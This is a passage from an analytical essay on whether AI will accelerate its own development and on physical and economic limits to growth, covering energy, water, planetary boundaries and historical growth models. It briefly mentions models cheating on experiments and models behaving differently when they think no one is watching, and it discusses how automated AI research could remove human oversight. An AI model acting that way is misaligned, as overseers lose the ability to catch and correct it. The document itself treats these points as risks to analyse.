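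Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion. His introduction to the essay said that AI in 2040 will look godlike either way. By November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) had come to doubt that this was the right question for AI safety. He has a point, because a model can help someone attack a power grid whether people or machines designed it. But an explosion would still affect how much warning society gets. In the accelerating case above, the first doubling leaves a year to prepare for the next model and the tenth leaves less than two months.

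### Chips, experiments and measurable goals

The need for experiments and hardware can slow AI's self-improvement even if AI never runs out of ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, a hundredfold increase in labour on the same chips raises research output only tenfold. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), gives examples from his own company, which makes a device about as complicated as a mobile phone. A factory takes three months to make a chip. A boat from China takes three weeks, which more intelligence would not shorten, and a supplier may then turn out to have sent the wrong part.

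These delays limit how quickly companies can add chips, but a better training method can work on the chips they already have. The acceleration at Anthropic did not depend on faster growth in training compute. Hardware therefore seems more likely to limit how long an explosion could last than to prevent one from starting. Software alone could still produce a few doublings faster than any legislature could respond.

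Another objection is that AI can't improve itself without a measurable goal. Cindy Wu, replying to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague ideas into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research already has good measures. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves.

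Patel also accepts that data matters a lot. He and a Princeton student compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. But the data improved mainly because researchers filtered text and generated artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do this without expertise in any other field, so AI that can do their job could presumably do it too.

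His answer is convincing about models' ability but less so about their safety. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model will behave well when its inputs suggest that no one is watching. An automated researcher would therefore probably improve models' capabilities faster than their trustworthiness.

### Whether AI can speed up institutions too

The EU took 37 months to adopt the AI Act. By METR's central estimate for Anthropic, the company now makes as much progress in 37 months as it would have made in nearly six years at the earlier rate. If AI also made institutions twice as fast, they would be no further behind than before.

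MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments and others to start building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, so that people already know how to use them when an explosion begins. They also want governments to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI. They don't think AI can solve the whole problem, because some decisions will come before AI is good enough to help with them, and agreements to share power are easier to make before anyone knows who will be ahead.

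AI could already help regulators with much of their work, such as reading thousands of public comments, comparing drafts, or looking for loopholes of the kind that spoiled Nevada's law on driverless cars. If such work took up a third of the time needed to make a law, and AI did it instantly, governments would make laws one and a half times as fast. The AI Act would have taken about 25 months instead of 37. That would be a large improvement, but smaller than the acceleration METR found.

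Much of the remaining time goes on negotiation or on waiting periods that legislators set deliberately. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the American approval of the first COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA's advisers held a key meeting almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. That is a long time in a pandemic, but notice periods also let outsiders study the evidence and object, and people would still need time to read documents that a computer wrote quickly.

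Governments would also have to adopt these tools, and they are usually slow to adopt new technology. Many of the best models come from the companies that regulators are supposed to oversee, so an agency would be wise to compare advice from different developers' models. Those companies will always have the newest models first, and if AI development accelerates, a head start of a few months becomes a larger advantage with each doubling.

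OpenAI makes a similar argument about its own research, saying that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. Whether this helps depends on how much of the work companies assign to safety. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

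### Machine tools and computers as precedents

People have long used tools to make better tools. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that could cut unusually accurate screws. A lathe uses a long screw to guide its cutting tool, so a more accurate screw made a better lathe, which could cut a more accurate screw. Engineers kept improving machine tools in this way for generations. But the lathe did only the cutting, and people still had to find each error and work out how to correct it.

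Computers are a closer precedent, because engineers use them to design new chips. Nobody could arrange the billions of transistors on a modern chip by hand. Yet progress did not accelerate. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled at a steady rate of about once every two years. OpenAI (2026) cites an estimate that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Computers helped engineers design better computers for half a century, but new ideas became harder to find faster than that help grew, so the industry hired more researchers to keep up.

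This history is good evidence for Naam's view, and it shows that earlier technologies also sped up their own development. But a loop that no longer depends on people would be new. Chip-design software made engineers more productive, but companies still had to train every additional engineer. If AI could do all of a researcher's work, a company could add researchers by running more copies, and its number of researchers would grow as fast as its supply of chips.

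AI has not reached that point. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". For now, AI helps people build better AI much as chip-design software helps people design better chips, but with a much larger effect. How long that remains true depends on the tasks people still do at AI companies, such as choosing what to study and judging which results to trust.

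The people who do AI research also do some of the oversight. A researcher reading experiment results may notice that a model has cheated, refuse to go on, or resign and warn the public, as Jacob Coxon did. If AI takes over the research, companies will have to replace these checks deliberately. Outsiders will also have fewer people to ask. METR's assessment, for example, relied partly on information from about fifteen employees.

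## Whether a finite planet limits technological growth

Even if AI eventually does all of its own research, companies will still need land, electricity and water to run it. The worry that technology is speeding up just as the planet runs out of room goes back at least to a 1955 essay by John von Neumann. He was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme.

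### Von Neumann's argument about room

In the Fortune article *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) began by arguing that industry had, since the eighteenth century, produced cheaper energy, better means of control and faster communications. People still took as long as ever to react, decide and change their habits, so they mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time rather than to finish the same things sooner. Businesses, armies and states came to cover more territory.

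Von Neumann thought this expansion had acted as a safety factor, because a larger area could absorb the tensions that new technology caused. The expansion had to end once it covered the whole Earth. His main example was war. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia had enough land to retreat into. Nuclear weapons and long-range aircraft then made every country too small. He worried that a mistake would now affect everyone and leave nowhere to recover from it, not that oil or metal would run out.

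He rejected banning the most dangerous technologies because useful and harmful techniques were too closely connected. Even military secrecy kept them apart for only about five years. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and a world able to enforce it would already have solved its international problems. The only option he saw left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He offered no detailed plan, since most first guesses about how technology will change society turn out to be wrong.

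Von Neumann's advice resembles Collingridge's later preference for decisions that are easy to correct, but it is harder to follow because the decisions have to be right, whereas Collingridge assumed that people would make mistakes. Someone who decides correctly 99.9 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of getting a thousand decisions right in a row. Still, nuclear arms control developed through many modest agreements, much as von Neumann expected.

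His forecasts for the years up to 1980 and shortly after were mixed. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air", and that people would use coal and oil mainly to make chemicals. In 1980 nuclear plants supplied about 8 percent of the world's electricity, and customers still paid for power. He expected governments to start controlling the climate within a few decades, for instance by spreading dark material on ice to melt it, but no government can control the climate today. He was right that computers would run industrial processes and help with planning.

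In the essay, von Neumann also wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Few people were discussing this in 1955. But he used it to show that people could alter the climate deliberately, and didn't list it among the dangers. People have since changed the global climate, as he thought they would, but they did it accidentally, by burning fuels he expected them to stop using.

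AI weakens his assumption that human reactions set the pace, because software agents can attack a computer network without waiting for a person. People then have less time to correct a mistake, and the planet is already too small for them to get away from it.

### What *The Limits to Growth* modelled

The best-known argument about running out of resources is *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution.

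In the model's standard run, industry uses up the richest ores and the most accessible fuel first. Each further tonne then takes more machinery to extract, which leaves less money to replace worn-out factories, until they wear out faster than their owners can replace them. Industrial output falls early in the twenty-first century, food production falls with it, and the population shrinks a few decades later. When the researchers doubled the supply of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse. They got a stable world only by limiting both population and industry.

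In the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, delays cause growth to end in collapse instead of levelling off. Pollution takes years to do its damage, and people take more years to respond, so growth continues past what the planet can support. The book is therefore partly an argument about slow oversight.

The book also explained why a large reserve is less reassuring when consumption is growing. If a reserve would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it lasts

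ln(1 + rs) / r

years. In 1972 the world's known oil would have lasted 31 years at the current rate. With use growing by 3.9 percent a year, it would have lasted only 20. Five times as much oil would have lasted 155 years at a constant rate, but only 50 with growth.

The 20-year figure was conditional, though critics often quote it as a failed prediction that oil would run out in 1992. It assumed that consumption would keep growing rapidly and that no more oil would be found. Instead, consumption grew by little more than 1 percent a year after the 1973 oil crisis, and companies found much more oil. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses International Energy Agency figures that put the remaining resources at 6.16 trillion barrels, enough for 173 years at the present rate of use, although much of this oil would be expensive to extract.

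Later researchers compared the model's scenarios with what happened. In 2008 the Australian scientist Graham Turner found that thirty years of data matched the standard run best. In 2021 Gaya Herrington used newer data and a later version of the model, and found the closest match with two scenarios. One assumes twice the resources and ends in collapse, while the other assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. These scenarios hardly differ before about 2020, so the data can't yet show which of them the world is following. Almost any model that assumed continued growth would also have matched the data well up to then.

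### Prices, substitutes and things nobody sells

Economists objected in the 1970s that such models had no prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less of it, mining companies look for more, and engineers find substitutes, as they did when glass fibre replaced copper in telephone cables. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would be no higher in 1990. All five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was somewhat lucky in his dates, as economists later calculated that Ehrlich would have won in most of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008.

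The objection is strong for metals and fuels, which someone owns and sells, but much weaker for the atmosphere. A factory has to pay for the copper it uses but can release carbon dioxide for free unless a government makes it pay, so rising prices don't give anyone a reason to stop before the damage is done. A stable climate also has no substitute that a company could sell.

### Nine planetary boundaries

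Concern has moved from running out of materials to damaging the natural systems that people depend on. In 2009 the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and his colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries, which are estimated limits on human pressure on the environment. Crossing them raises the risk of large and lasting damage. The boundaries cover climate change, loss of species and ecosystems, land use, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser, ocean acidity, fine particles in the air, the ozone layer, and new substances such as plastics.

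For each process, the scientists chose something to measure and set the boundary at the cautious end of the range in which they think serious risk begins. For carbon dioxide, this range runs from 350 to 450 parts per million. The concentration in the air passed 350 in the late 1980s and is now above 420. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries, all except those for the ozone layer and fine particles.

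Rockström's group counted three crossed planetary boundaries in 2009. The rise to seven overstates how quickly things got worse, because scientists had not yet set values for some of the boundaries at that time. AI caused little of the damage, which came mainly from farming, forestry and burning fossil fuels.

In 2012 the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group, argued that six of the nine processes have no global threshold. Fertiliser from Iowa can kill fish in the Gulf of Mexico, for example, but using less of it in Iowa won't help a lake in China. The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm warned in 2018 that a supposedly safe limit on the loss of species could encourage people to treat all losses below it as harmless. Defenders of the boundaries reply that they mark rising risk rather than a point of sudden collapse, and that local damage can add up to a global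 problem.

Both sides have a point about different uses of the framework. It is a good list of pressures to watch, and the direction of most of them is clear. But the count of seven breaches out of nine doesn't show how many years are left. It treats slight and enormous breaches alike, and it depends on choosing the cautious end of a range, which is a judgement about how much risk to accept.

### How governments protected the ozone layer

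The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Its protection is the best example of governments dealing with a global limit in time. Thomas Midgley, the American chemist who had discovered the lead additive for petrol, helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. They were much safer than earlier refrigerants because they were neither flammable nor toxic, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

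In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew, and the industry said the science was uncertain.

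In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Scientists had expected the ozone layer to thin slowly. An American satellite had recorded similar readings, but the processing software had flagged them as possible errors.

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before they had firm proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The treaty required countries to cut production of the main CFCs by about half before the end of the century. DuPont, the largest producer, announced the following March that it would stop making them. Governments then tightened the treaty to require rich countries to end nearly all production by 1996. Poorer countries got more time, along with money to help them switch. Members could not trade CFCs with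 countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually did.

Production of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99 percent. According to a 2022 UN assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Governments agreed on a treaty thirteen years after the first warning, but the Antarctic recovery will have taken about ninety years because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Even a fairly quick political response can therefore leave several generations with the damage.

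Climate change is much harder to stop than ozone depletion was. A few dozen companies made CFCs, which were a small part of their business, and chemists soon had usable replacements. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and some countries depend on selling them. CFCs also threatened people in rich countries with cancer in their own lifetimes, while much of the harm from carbon dioxide falls on poorer countries and later generations.

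Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers, and like fossil fuels, it has uses almost everywhere. It is also harder to monitor than either, because air samples cannot reveal that a company is training a dangerous model. In 2018 scientists noticed from such samples that someone was still making a banned CFC, and others traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

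### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used estimates of electricity use by data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI and most other online services. It earlier estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and projected 945 TWh in 2030, figures repeated in *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (Farid, Towkee and Nasreen, 2026). In April 2026 the IEA estimated consumption of 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh in 2030, which would be about 3 percent of the world's electricity (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Its latest projection, from November, is roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). All three projections imply growth of about 14 to 16 percent a year.

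The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to IEA figures reported in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. Data centres used 1.7 percent of it. Their consumption rose by 17 percent that year, while global demand rose by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Even so, they accounted for only about a twelfth of the global increase. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* also attributes growth in demand to industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning.

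AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use, since they also store photographs, stream films and process payments. The IEA estimates that consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025 and will triple by 2030. All data centres together used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, so AI-focused centres added at most that much, assuming other computing did not shrink. Because their consumption grew by half, the increase was a third of their new total, which was therefore at most about 210 TWh, or 0.7 percent of the world's electricity. AI's true share could be higher or lower, because ordinary data centres run some AI and AI-focused ones also do other work.

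The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If people replaced every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. But making videos, reasoning at length and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as one of these queries. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while energy consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by half, those centres did about fifteen times as much work as the year before.

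Efficiency has sometimes kept up with demand. Farid and colleagues cite a study by Masanet and others, which found that the amount of computing in data centres rose about 550 percent from 2010 to 2018 while their electricity use rose only 6 percent. Companies achieved this partly by moving work from small, half-idle machines to large shared ones, and they can't repeat that saving indefinitely.

### Local shortages of power and water

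Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they can take a large share of one region's. *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, from the IET, a British engineering institution, reports that 140 proposed data centres in the UK could need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's present peak demand. Running constantly at that level, they would use 438 TWh a year, about nine-tenths of what all the world's data centres used in 2025, though most of them probably won't be built soon. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that electricity demand in the United States will rise by close to 2 percent this year, and lists data centres as one of the main reasons.

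A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills, depending on the local grid. If power is scarce, the utility may have to build new plants and lines, and everyone's bills may rise. But a large, steady customer can lower prices in a region with spare capacity by sharing the fixed costs. The IEA thinks regulators can avoid much of the harm if they decide in advance who pays for upgrades and data centres agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

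Shortages of equipment are already slowing AI down. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, developers are waiting for grid connections, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027. These limits come from manufacturing and planning, so unlike a true planetary limit, they may disappear within a few years. For now, they give governments some control over AI's growth, because a company that can release a new model in a day still needs permission to connect a large data centre.

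Water is an even more local problem. Many data centres evaporate water to cool their computers, and many power stations need it too. Researchers cited by Farid and colleagues estimated that AI would require 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres a year by 2027. That is less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 4,000 billion cubic metres of fresh water that people take each year from rivers, lakes and wells, mostly for farming. But a study using 2018 data found that the American West and Southwest had about a fifth of the country's data-centre servers and around 70 percent of the industry's water footprint after adjusting for scarcity.

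Farid and colleagues propose sending AI requests to places with more water. In their simulation, the scarcity-adjusted water use per request differed 11.8-fold between sites. Nearly all of this range comes from their weighting, which counts a litre in the driest places as eleven times a litre in the wettest. A litre surely matters more in Arizona than in Scotland, but the researchers had to choose how much more. Companies could help by publishing their water use for each site, since a global total doesn't show where that use does harm.

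### Why energy use can't grow forever on Earth

The need to shed heat limits energy use more firmly than any supply of fuel does. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Nachtrieb and Smith put human energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of about 20 terawatts (TW). The Earth receives about 174,000 TW of sunlight, reflects 30 percent of it and absorbs the rest, about 122,000 TW.

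Suppose that energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or roughly tenfold each century. The number of years n until it equals the absorbed sunlight is given by

20 × 1.023^n = 122,000

so n = ln(6,100) / ln(1.023), or about 380 years. The Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature in kelvins would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19. By this simple estimate, the average surface temperature would go from 15°C to about 70°C. Trouble would start much earlier. Waste heat alone would add the first degree after about 195 years, and sooner if the warming melted ice that reflects sunlight.

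Nuclear fusion would not help, because the problem is heat, not fuel. Solar power helps for a while, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but it can't supply more energy than arrives as sunlight. More efficient chips also only postpone the limit. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, note that present logic circuits typically release about 100,000 times as much heat as the theoretical minimum for conventional computing. Reaching that minimum would allow about 17 more doublings of computation for the same energy.

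The calculation rules out endless growth in energy use on Earth, but it isn't a forecast, because nothing forces energy use to keep growing by 2.3 percent a year. Americans use about as much energy now as in 2000, although their economy has grown by more than half. Part of the reason is that other countries now make more of the goods Americans buy. Expensive power, a smaller population or a lack of further uses for energy could stop growth centuries before waste heat does. A limit that is centuries away gives little guidance about AI policy in the next ten years.

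### Two papers that bring the heat limit close

Nachtrieb and Smith put the limit much sooner, calculating that waste heat could raise the Earth to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They get this figure by applying the recent 15 percent yearly growth of data centres to all human energy use, including cars, heating and steel. They also give AI's share of electricity in 2024 as 1.5 percent, but this was the share used by all data centres, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported, citing the IEA.

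If 15 percent growth started from data centres' actual energy use, it would take about 106 years to reach the same point, and the industry would have to grow about eight-million-fold without a pause. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list things that could slow it, such as rising electricity prices and a shortage of training data. Smith works for Blue Origin, which builds rockets, and he and Nachtrieb call collecting solar energy in space "the obvious next step" if AI's energy demand keeps growing. That connection doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but the conclusion depends entirely on the assumed growth.

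The limit in Zhu and Zhu is closer still, at 6.5 years. They calculate how much heat the Earth can store before it warms by another 0.3°C and reaches 1.5°C above its pre-industrial temperature. They divide this by the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. They treat the whole imbalance as waste heat from human activity, but a comparison of the heat flows shows that nearly all of it is heat from sunlight trapped by greenhouse gases.

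| Flow of energy | Terawatts | Share of the Earth's energy imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 0.055 | 0.008% |
| All human energy use | 20 | 3% |
| Earth's energy imbalance | 694 | 100% |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 122,000 | about 176 times as large |

Eliminating the heat from every data centre would hardly change Earth's energy imbalance. Zhu and Zhu concede that carbon emissions are the main cause today and AI's heat is a minor factor, which leaves little support for their proposal to make AI's heat a tenth planetary boundary. The world may well pass 1.5°C of warming within a few years, but mainly because of greenhouse gases. Zhu and Zhu are also wrong to treat 1.5°C as the point at which the global ecosystem collapses. Governments chose it as a target, and the risks grow with each fraction of a degree, both below and above it.

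AI's carbon emissions matter more than its heat. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 percent of emissions from the world's electricity generation.

### Whether AI could reduce the pressure

AI can also save energy. It can help grid operators send more power through existing lines, spot failing equipment early and run factories with less fuel. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3 percent of the energy the world's consumers use. That is more than three times what data centres would use in 2030 under the latest projection. Technology companies also signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and they are helping to fund the development of new kinds of nuclear reactor and battery.

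The savings depend on thousands of firms adopting AI, and many are slow to do so. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. A data centre starts to draw power on the day it opens, so AI may increase electricity use years before it brings the savings.

Economic growth could also cancel the savings. The IEA calculates that if AI makes the economy grow faster, the world could use 1 to 4 percent more energy in 2035 than it otherwise would, about as much as AI might save. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such indirect effects deserve more attention than the electricity and water AI uses directly, though they accept that these effects are hard to measure. For example, AI that makes oil cheaper to find could add far more carbon dioxide than the computers it runs on.

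O'Neill and colleagues expect this rebound to outweigh the savings from efficiency, because they argue that when a factory becomes more efficient, its owners produce and sell more. They note that over 80 percent of studies describe AI's effects on the environment as positive, but that most of these cover single applications and leave out the wider economy. Their most pessimistic case, an environmental catastrophe, depends on explosive economic growth, which may not happen. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than any extra growth from AI would.

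O'Neill and colleagues propose, among other remedies, a cap on total resource use. Under a cap, a more efficient factory can produce more, but total resource use can't rise. The Montreal Protocol worked this way, with governments limiting how much CFC each country could produce instead of asking manufacturers to put less in every refrigerator. The world has no comparable limit on carbon dioxide, so whether AI's savings reduce emissions will depend largely on what people do with the energy and money they save.

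## How strong the case is for calling AI a unique turning point

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other. People who apply the term to AI usually mean that the rate of economic growth is changing, that the choices people make now will have unusually lasting effects, or that AI is unlike any earlier technology.

Each claim can be true without the others. The Industrial Revolution changed the rate of economic growth. The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 made choices that have lasted more than two centuries, and they needed no new technology to do it. Nuclear weapons were unlike any earlier weapon but had little effect on economic growth.

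*Against the singularity hypothesis* similarly distinguishes accelerating growth from a discontinuity in human history. A believer in a "singularity" has to name some quantity, show that its growth will accelerate, and show that this will cause a discontinuity. METR's time horizons are good evidence of accelerating growth in the length of software tasks that AI can do, but the claim that this growth will cause a discontinuity would need separate evidence.

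### Why the economy can't keep growing at this rate

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks the present is unusual whatever happens with AI. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

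Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

Some readers objected to Karnofsky's claim about the limits to growth, arguing that creative people could keep improving life without using more material. He defended the claim in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Better songs and medicines do add value without adding atoms, but for the objection to hold, a single atom would have to become worth more than everything the world now produces. Even *This can go on pt 1*, a reply to Karnofsky, accepts that 2 percent growth for so long seems unfeasibly high.

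If today's rate of economic growth can last for only about 82 more centuries, this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. Karnofsky sees three ways for the present pattern to end. Growth could slow to nothing, it could accelerate until it hits physical limits, or a catastrophe could wreck the economy.

Other readers asked why they should care about something thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers by imagining an observer billions of years old, to whom modern growth has only just begun and will soon be over. The argument applies to 1950 and 5000 as much as to 2026, so a legislator can't use it to judge whether the change will come in the next decade. But it does show that expecting steady growth to continue indefinitely is a bold prediction too.

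### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson looked for a pattern in past changes in the pace of economic growth. He fitted estimates of world output going back two million years with a series of growth "modes", each with its own steady doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
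| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. According to Open Philanthropy, it took from 2000 to 2019 to double. Hanson attributes the difference to the move from farming to industry, which he says is slow and still under way.

Economies grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brings a similar speedup, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson calls this fantastic, but says forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. He mentions computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause.

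The precision is misleading, because Hanson also tried a simpler model that fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, and in that model the next doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years. His preferred model gives three estimates of when the next mode should arrive, 1976, 1996 and 2072, and the first two had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000. When he tested both models on data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred one predicted only 22-fold.

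A larger problem is that Hanson has only two such transitions in the human economy to generalise from. The data are also poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel found that one widely used set of estimates, for the years from 10,000 to 400 BC, seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single jump explains this at least as well as a long history of acceleration.

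One commenter on his essay said that growth since 1500, where the data are better, looks like continuous acceleration rather than a few separate steps. Another commenter pointed out that any curve will fit if the person drawing it doesn't say how large the errors may be. AI Impacts, a research group, finds in *Historical economic growth trends* that the long-run trend implies enormous acceleration this century, but that growth over the past fifty years has lagged far behind that trend.

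The most famous curve of this kind showed the human population becoming infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that recently passed. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues produced it in 1960 by fitting a formula to 24 estimates of past population. The exact date was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The formula's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

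*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula worked well until the 1990s. It implied that the population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025, but the population now grows by less than 1 percent a year. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) points out that von Foerster himself thought social, biological or ecological limits would keep the population from reaching infinity. The curve correctly showed that the pattern had to break, but it could not show that this would happen because parents chose to have fewer children.

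AI has not yet changed the growth rate of the world economy. Karnofsky notes that annual growth has generally stayed between slightly below zero and about 7 percent. Several years of growth well above 7 percent would be strong evidence of a new mode of growth, but until then the claim that AI will bring one is a forecast.

### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". If humanity acted wisely over the next few centuries, he thought, it would survive its most dangerous and decisive period. William MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) asks whether this is likely to be true.

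He defines a time as influential if a given amount of money or effort, spent directly on doing good, can be expected to achieve a lot. This depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future but had no way of knowing how was not influential in this sense.

MacAskill describes two views on which we would be living at the hinge of history. On the first, new weapons and technologies have made extinction unusually likely, and the danger will pass once people become wiser or settle other planets. On the second, someone will soon invent a technology, usually thought to be greater-than-human AI, that lets them fix their values in place for the rest of history.

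His main objection concerns the prior, which is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. In a 2019 version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he supposed that civilisation might last for a million centuries. Only one of them can be the most influential, so the prior that it is ours is one in a million. Evidence then changes the odds by a simple rule:

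odds afterwards = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose someone finds evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if we live at the hinge of history than if we don't. That evidence would raise a prior of one in a million to only about 0.1 percent. It would raise a prior of one in a hundred to about 91 percent, because odds of 1 to 99 would become 1,000 to 99. The table shows the results for other priors and for weaker evidence.

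| Prior | Evidence 3 times likelier | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% | 98% |

A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of roughly 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill thinks the case for the hinge can't be anywhere near strong enough, because it consists of informal arguments about the future. The case for AI relies less on such arguments than it did when he wrote, because METR now measures what models can do and how fast they improve. But the claim is about how long today's choices will last, and METR's measurements provide little evidence about that.

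He also finds the claim "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet nobody doubts their eyes when they see a random-looking one. If the cards come out in perfect order, the likelier explanation is that nobody shuffled them. In the same way, someone who concludes that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. (MacAskill also mentions the possibility that we live in a computer simulation of an important period, but he prefers the duller explanation that some of the arguments are weak.)

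### Toby Ord's higher prior

Toby Ord replied to the 2019 version that its conclusion depended mostly on the prior, and that the prior was wrong. If humanity dies out or one group makes its values permanent, no later century can decide the future, so earlier centuries should get a higher prior than later ones.

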